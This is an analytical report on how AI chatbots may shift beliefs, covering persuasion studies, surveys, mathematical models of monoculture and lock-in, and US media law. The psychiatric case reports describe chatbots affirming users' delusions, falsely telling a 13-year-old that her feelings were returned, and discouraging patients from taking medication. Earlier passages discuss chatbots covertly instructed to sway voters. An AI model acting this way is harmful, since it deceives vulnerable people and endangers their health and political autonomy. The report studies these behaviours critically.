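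Small political effects could also matter without showing up in studies of this size. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect like theirs might decide a close election. With the 2,566 people who answered their final survey, the standard error on the hypothetical vote was 1.36 points. Reliably detecting a half-point shift, about what Fox News achieved, would have taken roughly 150,000 people. Finding nothing in an experiment with a few thousand participants is therefore compatible with an influence as large as Fox News's, though it doesn't show that such an influence exists.

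Use of chatbots for politics may also grow. Claude's Election Day figures suggest that people discuss politics with it more just when they are making up their minds, so a chatbot covertly instructed to sway users might have many more chances to do so in November than in August. The first people to ask chatbots about politics are probably those who follow it most closely, whose opinions are the hardest to change. If less interested voters start asking too, the average user will be easier to influence.

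Models are also becoming more persuasive. In 2025 chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign videos, but by March 2026 Chen and colleagues found that leading models outperformed campaign advertisements. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by its effect, so a model that is twice as persuasive halves the cost per persuaded voter. But 98% of voters don't answer the chatbot's text message, and a more persuasive model still can't persuade them.

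Something other than persuasive ability held back the chatbot in the field experiment. In a test before launch, both of its models had changed people's views of basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly. Stronger models would make a bigger difference if they became better at attracting attention or at slipping a point unnoticed into an unrelated conversation. Companies already train chatbots to be pleasant to use, and a chatbot that people enjoy talking to will have more chances to persuade them than one that texts them about the midterms.

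## Surveys of use and trust, and case reports of delusion

Surveys can show how many people are exposed to chatbots' influence, and case reports can show how badly a conversation may go. Both are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may not do what they say they do in a survey, and a case report describes one patient with nobody to compare them to.

The wording of a question can greatly change a survey's result. In August 2025, 25% of Americans said they got news from chatbots, though most of them did so only rarely (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*). In February 2026, Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots to get news, and only 13% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbot use had been growing, so the drop is almost certainly due to the change in the question.

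### How many people ask

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use one daily. The most common purpose is looking things up, at 42%. A fifth get medical advice from chatbots, and a tenth get emotional support. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI answers without using a chatbot. ChatGPT is used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 8% for Grok, whose political slant has attracted much attention.

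News is a minor use of AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States. People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already, and use is above average on both the far left and the far right. This supports the earlier guess that the first people to discuss politics with chatbots are among the hardest to sway.

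Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that before the 2026 midterms, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. The 10% figure could be consistent with Anthropic's records, in which only one conversation in 10,000 included a request for voting advice. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,000 a year, so if one in ten such people asked for voting advice once a year, one conversation in 10,000 would include such a request.

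Many more people might be willing to ask a chatbot for help choosing a candidate. In a March 2026 poll by Verasight, 37% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat comfortable with such help (*Views on AI in elections*).

### How quickly chatbots spread

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the following month. Facebook is the nearest precedent for one company having an audience that large. It took more than eight years to reach a billion monthly users, and now has about three billion.

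Within the United States, the spread of chatbots looks less unusual.

| Medium | Earlier share | Later share | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Almost no households in 1920 | 40% of households in 1930 | 4 |
| Television | 9% of households in 1950 | 65% of households in 1955 | 11 |
| Internet | 14% of adults in 1995 | About half of adults in 2000 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | 18% of adults in 2023 | 44% of adults in 2026 | 9 |

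ChatGPT has spread faster than radio and about as fast as television did in its years of fastest growth. The comparison is rough, because a household counts as having television even if only one person watches it, and Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026. People also had to buy an expensive set to watch television at home, while they can use a chatbot for free on a phone they already own. American households with a set in 1950 had it on for more than four hours a day, and few people spend that long with a chatbot.

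People also seem to be using AI more often. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%.

### What people say about trust

According to the Reuters Institute, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. A single survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

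When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how often they could trust information from AI, 76% said hardly ever or only some of the time. Yet 20% of respondents used it for medical advice. People can distrust a source in general and still believe its answer to a specific question, such as one about a rash. People also moved towards a biased writing assistant's position even after researchers had warned them about it, so stated distrust is weak evidence that people resist influence.

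Only 20% of Americans say it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Among Americans who get news from chatbots, Pew found that 24% find it easy to tell what is true, 33% find it difficult and 42% aren't sure.

Across 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those who could have clicked. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify something. These answers are self-reported, though, and people probably overstate how diligent they are.

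### Children

British children use chatbots more than adults do. In a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 by the communications regulator Ofcom, 81% of those who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The adult figure was 64%, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day, just over half had used them for schoolwork, and 9% had used them for company or someone to talk to.

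Children may also be less wary than adults. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) found that 40% of teenagers who use AI would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a person, and 43% would trust it less. Older media still have a better reputation. In 2025, 82% of British 12- to 15-year-olds told Ofcom that television provides trustworthy news, and about half said the same of social media.

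A chatbot is more likely to influence a child's beliefs through advice than through homework help. The nearest precedent for homework help is the textbook, but a child who asks about fractions isn't taking a course in politics, as the Chinese students were. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that 23% of British children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice, such as what to wear or how to approach a conversation with a friend.

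### The belief that other people are easily swayed

People may fear AI's influence partly because they overestimate how easily others are swayed. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison (1983) coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that a message will influence others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets telling Black American troops on Iwo Jima that this was a white man's war. The unit's white officers withdrew it the next day, although nothing suggested that the leaflets had affected the troops.

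Later researchers have found the effect many times. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi (2023) found that it was the best predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was. People who thought others were much more gullible than themselves saw the greatest danger.

Views of AI fit this pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expect it to harm them personally. The question covered all kinds of harm, including harm to jobs, so it doesn't test the third-person effect, which is about persuasion. A retired person with no job to lose could reasonably expect AI to harm society more than themselves.

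The third-person effect, in which most people think they are harder to influence than others, supports the sceptic less than it seems. People may be overestimating the influence on others or underestimating the influence on themselves. Experiments with writing assistants and biased algorithms suggest the second mistake, since participants often failed to notice how much they had been influenced. The surveys can't show how much each mistake contributes to the gap.

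### What false alarms prove

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children in a study of several hundred were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben opens *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this case. Orben argues that each new medium alarms the public, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start from nothing instead of using what they learned about the last medium. In her account, a newer technology arrives before they reach a conclusion, and the alarm shifts to it.

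Orben mainly complains that the research comes too late to help anyone, which doesn't imply that each technology was harmless. But the history of past alarms does affect how much a new one should count as evidence of harm. Suppose that one new medium in five does serious harm, and that someone thinks people raise the alarm about 80% of harmful media and 10% of harmless ones. On hearing a new alarm, they will put the chance of harm at 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If they then learn from history that people actually raise the alarm about 60% of harmless media, the chance falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.48), or 25%.

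These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why past false alarms should make people less confident in a new alarm without refuting it. The final figure is still slightly above the starting figure of one in five. The history of false alarms also has no bearing on direct evidence, such as an experiment showing that a chatbot changed people's minds.

The list of false alarms is also biased, because people don't call a warning a panic when it comes true. For example, people don't usually count the fear of Nazi radio as a technology panic. Other alarms may look false because people acted on them and prevented the harm, as when governments responded to fears about broadcasting by requiring stations to be impartial.

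### Delusions in long conversations

The most serious reports of AI changing beliefs come from psychiatry. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept for about five hours over six nights, talked intensely with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of his conversations with the chatbot.

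The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. It told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", and when he asked what mania was, it suggested that his willingness to ask showed he wasn't manic. Emergency doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but the chatbot discouraged him from taking it and he refused, citing its advice. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. He recovered over the following weeks and later wrote that he had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

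Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to his refusing treatment, because he gave it as a reason at the time.

The same distinction applies to a 19-year-old man whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*. He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending his evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. The man improved over about three months after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot. Because they did both at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

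Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. This case is more suggestive of a chatbot's influence than the others because the conversations began long before she reached hospital. But she also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so a physical illness could have contributed.

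Shah and Morrin cite an earlier case in which a patient became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. The bromide caused the psychosis, and a bad health magazine could have given the same advice.

The amount of evidence is easy to overestimate. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its sources as cases, but some are commentaries and reviews rather than reports on patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, researchers posed as users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced these delusions to varying degrees, and did worse when the user only hinted at them.

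In the best-known estimate of frequency, OpenAI calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin convert to 560,000 people. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia alone. At that rate, more than two million of ChatGPT's weekly users would have it. OpenAI's figure could therefore be this high even if ChatGPT had never made anybody ill.

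The estimate also depends on automated analysis of conversations, which is unreliable for rare conditions. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would flag more people than OpenAI's whole total. The figure shows that many people who may be seriously ill are talking to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to care how it answers them, but it doesn't measure how many of them became ill because of using it.

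### From influencing machines to machines that reply

Delusions about technology are older than chatbots. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was controlling his mind with a machine called the Air Loom. The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk collected similar cases in *On the Origin of the "Influencing Machine" in Schizophrenia* (1919). His patients described machines with boxes, cranks, wheels and batteries that put thoughts into their heads or took them away. One woman believed that a machine in Berlin was shaped like her body, and that she felt the blow whenever someone struck it.

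Borut Škodlar and colleagues (2008) examined records of patients with schizophrenia in Ljubljana from 1881 to 2000 and found that delusions of outside control with technical themes became much more common after radio and television spread. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* makes the same point about the internet. This supports the parity objection, because a delusion can take its content from a technology that didn't cause the illness. A patient who thinks the newsreader is sending them messages would probably have had some other delusion before broadcasting existed.

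But Noah really did tell a sick young man that he was right about his medication, whereas the newsreader never answered and Tausk's machines existed only in the patients' minds. The nearest precedent is the influence of another person. Psychiatrists have long recognised a rare condition called *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion, usually from someone with more authority. The classic treatment is to separate the two people, much as the care plan separated the man in his thirties from ChatGPT. With a chatbot, though, the patient usually supplies the delusion, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates.

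Online communities are a still closer parallel to chatbots. Vaughan Bell and colleagues (2006) studied websites where people wrote about being victims of mind control. Psychiatrists judged the accounts to be delusional, and the writers had formed a network that supported one another's beliefs. So strangers could confirm a delusion in writing, at any hour, well before ChatGPT. But they had to find each other first, and they were also occupied with their own delusions. A chatbot responds to one person's concerns alone, and it has often already helped that person with ordinary work. The man in Shah and Morrin's report said he trusted ChatGPT because it had been reliable for years.

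Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger comes from a combination of a vulnerable person, very heavy use and a chatbot that flatters and makes things up. The length of a conversation may matter in itself. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes 180 test conversations in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue raised hateful beliefs with ten AI systems. Mainstream chatbots became more likely to give potentially harmful replies as the conversations went on. These conversations had at most ten prompts, whereas the chat log of the girl in Aquilina's report had thousands of messages.

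Models don't always agree with users, however. The man in his thirties later gave one of his prompts to a different model, which suggested that he see a doctor.

### What a controlled study would need

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions. Researchers could instead follow heavy and light users and count who becomes psychotic. But early psychosis can itself cause sleeplessness and long nights online, so they would need dated chat logs to establish whether the psychosis or the heavy use came first. They would also have to account for drug use, isolation and family history.

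The study would have to be very large, because only about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 90,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.6 million in each. Only AI companies and national health services have records on that scale. A large effect might show up in national figures without a special study. If half of adults use chatbots and this doubled their risk, the national rate would rise by half.

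Researchers could much more easily find out whether chatbots make an existing illness worse. Doctors could take patients who already use chatbots heavily, randomly assign half to a restriction like the one in the two adult cases, and give everyone the same medication. If 30% of patients relapsed within a year under ordinary use and 20% under the restriction, about 290 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. To test whether AI is distinctive, the trial would need another group whose doctors restricted social media and forums instead.

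## Mathematical models of cost, concentration and feedback

Researchers can't run an experiment in which a whole country gets its opinions from one chatbot for twenty years, but they can build a mathematical model of such a country. A model shows only what follows from its assumptions, so a model in which AI ruins public debate is evidence about AI only if somebody has measured the quantities in it. Models are still useful for testing the parity objection, because building one requires specifying which quantity AI changes. If the same equations describe a school system with one number changed, AI differs from schools in degree, and the dispute is about the size of that number.

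### When every source makes the same mistake

Suppose that a thousand sources each lean one way or the other on some question, typically by about 10 points. If their slants are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average of all the sources is typically off by only 0.3 points. If the sources tend to lean the same way, averaging them helps much less. The formula is

spread of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

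Here s is the spread of a single source's slant, n is the number of sources, and r is the correlation between their slants. r is 0 when the slants are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Adding sources shrinks the term (1 − r)/n but does not change r. The table uses s = 10 and n = 1,000.

| Correlation (r) | Spread of the average (points) | Number of independent sources that would do as well |
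|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Concentration alone is not new. A single national curriculum has an r near 1, because every school teaches from the same document. So does a state broadcaster whose stations all read the same bulletin.

A high r across many countries and subjects would be more unusual. If 200 countries each had a curriculum with an unrelated slant of 10 points, the world's average would be off by only 0.7 points. If they all relied on AI models with an r of 0.5, the average would be off by 7.1 points. Even this has a partial precedent. For over a thousand years, doctors from Baghdad to Paris learned anatomy from Galen, a Greek physician who had mostly dissected animals, and many of them believed that the human lower jaw is made of two bones. But Galen's authority covered only medicine, and the medieval Church, whose authority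 covered far more subjects, had little influence in China.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of r = 0.77, so averaging all three models would leave about 92% of a single model's error. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

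That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two strangers who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without influencing each other.

Multiple-choice questions allow a better test, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

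Some wrong answers tempt everybody, though. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, shared mistakes made the questions look hard and the models look independent. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

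Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's is equally misled whether both models gave the same wrong answer because it was plausible or because they learned it from the same web page. The reason does matter for comparing AI with older media, because people writing rival textbooks might make the same plausible mistakes. Neither study tested textbooks.

Consulting several copies of one model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies that traded forecasts were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

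Models also seem to offer a narrower range of answers than older ways of looking things up. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) finds less diversity in model output than in web search, although the diversity of model output has generally grown over time. On topics specific to one country, model output reflects English sources more than sources in the local language, a slant that could spread across borders. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that when a question has many valid answers, leading models often repeat the same few standard ones.

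A high correlation is not always bad, because the size of the slant matters too. A villager who listens to only two of a thousand gossips is typically wrong by 7 points, even though the slants of all thousand may cancel out on average. A single source with a slant of 2 points would leave every villager better informed. But they would all be wrong in the same direction, so nobody would hear a disagreement that might expose the mistake.

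Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect if both were simply moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. As a group, Metaculus's forecasters also did much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

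### The price of a majority

Kunievsky (2025) argues in *Polarization by Design* that a ruler with cheap tools of persuasion may prefer a divided public to a united one.

The model has a ruling elite and two possible policies. Which policy the elite wants depends on the circumstances in each period, and it can't be sure what it will want next. It needs at least half the public on its side. It can pay to shift opinion, which then stays where the elite left it, but shifting twice as many people costs more than twice as much.

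In an invented example, 80% of the public supports the policy the elite wants now, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy next time. Getting its way is worth 1 to the elite. Shifting opinion costs k times the square of the shift, so moving 10% of the public costs 0.01k. Suppose k is 20 when the elite has only schools and newspapers. The elite then does nothing to shift opinion now. If it later wanted the other policy, it would have to win over 30% of the public. That would cost 1.8, more than the policy is worth, so it would give up.

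If AI cuts k to 5, the elite's best move is to spend 0.05 on lowering support for its currently preferred policy from 80% to 70%. It keeps its majority, and reversing the policy later would cost 0.2 instead of 0.45. Kunievsky calls this tendency a "polarization pull". Whenever a single elite shifts public opinion, the shift is towards an even split, and it happens faster when persuasion costs less.

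The result changes when Kunievsky adds a second elite with the same tools, which always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. Whoever is in power may now want a large majority, because the rival won't pay to overturn it if that costs more than the policy is worth. In the example, 72% support deters the rival when the cost parameter k is 20, but it takes 95% when k is 5. If k falls below 4, even unanimous support isn't safe. So expensive persuasion can encourage the elite in power to build a consensus. In Kunievsky's simulations, very cheap persuasion brings back the even split, since neither elite can stop the other from reversing its policy and both want a majority to be easy to win.

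The closest older example of this feedback loop is a government using schools and state media to shape the opinions it will later depend on. AI would change k, the cost of shaping opinions. It isn't clear that k has fallen very far, because nearly all the cost of a persuasive chatbot conversation comes from getting someone to start it, and AI has not made it much cheaper to get people's attention.

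The prediction for a single elite also fits the historical record badly. Governments that controlled both schools and broadcasting have usually tried to produce near-unanimous support, and China's politics textbooks made students more trusting of officials. Perhaps such governments value loyalty for its own sake, or fear a divided public more than the difficulty of changing course. The model includes neither motive. It also counts any even split as polarization, however mildly people hold their opinions.

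Kunievsky does not specify how persuasion works. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates it with 30 simple software agents, ten representing AI systems and twenty representing people, that post messages on a platform modelled on YouTube. In one scenario, the AI agents posted more often, adapted faster, had more influence on the recommendation algorithm and never gave up one extreme belief. In that scenario, 49% of the simulated people adopted the belief, compared with 5% when the AI agents had no advantages.

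Nearly all of this effect came from stubbornness. AI agents that held on to the extreme belief but had no other advantage converted 48% of the simulated people. Agents with every advantage except stubbornness converted 10%, even though they got most of the views. Missionaries and party newspapers are a precedent, since their message doesn't change either. AI would increase the number of such senders, because human campaigns are limited by the need to find zealots or pay people to spread the message. The simulated people did best when they listened to many channels. When they listened to only a few, up to 85% adopted the extreme belief.

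### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Beliefs could also converge without anyone trying to steer them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that it would happen like this:

1. People form beliefs from their own evidence and express them in writing.
2. Developers train a language model on that writing and on people's ratings of its answers.
3. People consult the model and treat its answer as independent support for what they already think.
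4. They have now counted their own evidence twice, so they are more confident than they should be.
5. Developers train the next version on what these more confident people write.

In the mathematical version, many people and one AI model try to estimate an unknown number. People keep taking their own measurements, each with some random error. The AI weights each person's stated belief by a, and each person weights the AI's stated belief by b. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as strong.

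If N − 1 people each become one unit more confident, the AI's confidence rises by (N − 1) × a, which in turn raises each person's confidence by (N − 1) × a × b. If that product is greater than 1, confidence grows with each round of feedback, and chance errors in the early measurements outweigh all the later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if and only if the product is 1 or less.

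If the AI adds up everybody's confidence, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in among 100 people, and much smaller weights would be enough for a chatbot with a billion users. If it averages their confidence instead, a is 1/(N − 1) and the product is b, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that weights tend to fall as groups grow. The result also requires people not to realize that the AI learned from people like them, since anyone who knew this could discount its agreement.

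Textbooks are the closest older feedback loop, because the people who write them learned from earlier textbooks. Teachers who had learned anatomy from Galen went on teaching Galen, sometimes with a dead body in front of them. When Andreas Vesalius published his corrections in 1543, his former teacher Jacobus Sylvius defended Galen by suggesting that the human body had changed since ancient times. This is close to what the model predicts, although anatomists eventually accepted Vesalius's corrections.

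AI would shorten the cycle, since companies release new models every few months and a textbook can last a generation. It might also raise b, if people trust chatbots more than books. Of these, only b affects whether lock-in happens, because the threshold doesn't depend on speed. A faster loop reaches the same result sooner and leaves less time for someone like Vesalius to intervene. Qiu and colleagues compare the loop to social media recommendations, which feed each user's tastes back to that user, whereas a language model pools everyone's.

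Their evidence is weaker than their proof. They simulated 100 people repeatedly consulting an authority, which had read all their opinions, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. The group's opinions always converged near one end of the scale. But GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both the people and the authority. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The convergence may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano behaves more than how people do.

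They also analysed about 740,000 real conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT, measuring the variety of moral, political or religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six tests pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

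Qiu and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops. A new version might be better at particular tasks and so attract particular questions, even if its developers had never trained it on users' conversations. And what people ask a chatbot about is not the same as what they believe.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

Lock-in requires AI to make people's ideas more similar, and researchers have studied this more directly. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 61 estimates from 19 studies. On average, AI use had a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect, which was stronger in narrowly defined tasks.

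Some individual studies show much larger effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a comparison of ideas for a new toy, in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of people's. It also describes a study of 52,000 chess players, whose opening moves became more alike when they used AI to analyse their games. Printed manuals of chess openings presumably also made players' openings more alike.

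The best evidence from ordinary use comes from the petition site Change.org, which introduced an AI tool for drafting petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it did so in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the comparison group. Access to the tool made petitions 23% more similar to one another and 49% longer. Raters thought the petitions produced with access were better written and more persuasive, but those petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

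The increase in length may weaken the finding about similarity. Researchers usually measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists match. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that some versions of this method rate longer texts as more alike regardless of content. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more uniform after the release of ChatGPT. When Liu and Shu allowed for length, that result disappeared, and so did an apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer sites.

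Liu and Shu count the petition study among those at risk, although they didn't reanalyse it and its version of the method may be less sensitive to length. They did recheck a randomized experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which found that people who saw a story idea from an AI wrote stories that were more alike, and the result held. AI can therefore make writing more uniform, but claims that whole websites have converged need more care than they have often received.

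Similar wording doesn't imply similar ideas either. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined the two separately in 61,565 entries to programming contests between 2019 and 2026. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. Programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and by May 2026 nearly 92% of the entries that set such a number used it. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike, but the contestants' approaches to the problem stayed as varied as before.

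Burtch's explanation is that people's work converges where they leave a choice to the AI and stays varied where they make the choice themselves. For example, a contestant tells the AI which method to use but lets it pick the starting number, which they don't care about. The contests also reward people for doing something different, so they are a favourable case for diversity. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that the AI's design also matters, as people's ideas became more varied when it asked them questions instead of making suggestions.

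If Burtch is right, AI should make beliefs more alike mainly through belief offloading. Someone who starts a petition already knows what they want and needs help only with the wording, but a voter who asks a chatbot whom to choose in a judicial race also leaves the conclusion to the chatbot. None of these studies measured whether such voters are starting to make more similar choices.

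## How courts and legislatures have treated each new medium

For more than a century, legislators and judges have had to decide whether film, radio, television or the internet influenced people so strongly that it needed its own rules, and lawyers have argued versions of the parity objection before them. They began making these decisions long before anyone could measure how a medium affected people's beliefs. Their decisions are good evidence of which differences people thought mattered, but weak evidence of which differences were real, because judges seldom saw reliable studies and a court may reject special rules merely because the government failed to prove its case.

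### A newspaper or a circus

In 1913 Ohio set up a board of censors that could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". The Mutual Film Corporation, which distributed a weekly newsreel as well as dramas, sued. Its lawyers argued that films belonged to the press because they helped form opinion on every kind of political, religious and social question. In *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Court called film exhibition "a business pure and simple" and thought films "capable of evil", especially because they were attractive and children watched them alongside adults.

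The Court also used a parity argument against the company, reasoning that if films deserved freedom because they conveyed ideas, then so did the circus, and states already licensed shows of that kind. The company thought the newspaper was the nearest precedent for film, and the Court's choice of the circus instead largely decided the case. In 1917 *Birth Control*, by the campaigner Margaret Sanger, became the first film banned under the ruling.

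The Court reversed its position in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes her pregnancy is holy, because officials found it "sacrilegious". The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered film. The profit motive did not remove that protection, since books and newspapers were also sold for profit. The Court added that even if film had a greater capacity for evil, that might justify some narrow controls but not general censorship.

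No one had since shown that films influenced people less than the judges of 1915 supposed. But the Court had begun applying the First Amendment to the states in the 1920s, and people had had four decades to get used to the cinema.

### Radio stations and newspapers

In 1964 the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small Pennsylvania radio station. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, told the station to give Cook free time to reply. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). It reasoned that because more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government could make licence holders share theirs.

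Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, and a Florida law entitled him to a printed reply. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously struck down the law because the government may not tell editors what to print. The Court acknowledged, in an opinion that didn't mention *Red Lion*, that critics might be right that a few owners controlled the press.

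Scarcity was a poor way to distinguish radio from newspapers. The United States had several times as many radio stations as daily newspapers, and many cities had only one paper. The contrast matters for AI because concentrated ownership is one of the better reasons to think AI is distinctive. Under *Tornillo*, concentration alone doesn't allow the government to make a company publish opinions it rejects.

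The Court gave a different reason in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). A New York station had played George Carlin's monologue about seven forbidden words at two in the afternoon, and a man who heard it in the car with his young son complained. By five votes to four, the Court let the Commission penalize such broadcasts. It held that broadcasting was "uniquely pervasive" because it entered the home without warning and reached children too young to read.

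### The internet, video games and feeds

Congress relied on similar reasoning in 1996, when it made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Court struck down most of that ban in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also written the main opinion in *Pacifica*, wrote that people seldom come across such material on the internet by accident, because finding it takes several deliberate steps.

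That makes sense for indecency, where the harm comes from unwanted exposure, but less sense for influence on belief. People seem easier to influence when they have gone to a source to learn something. The fact that users seek out what they read was a reason to give the internet more freedom, but it is also a reason to be concerned about a chatbot's slant.

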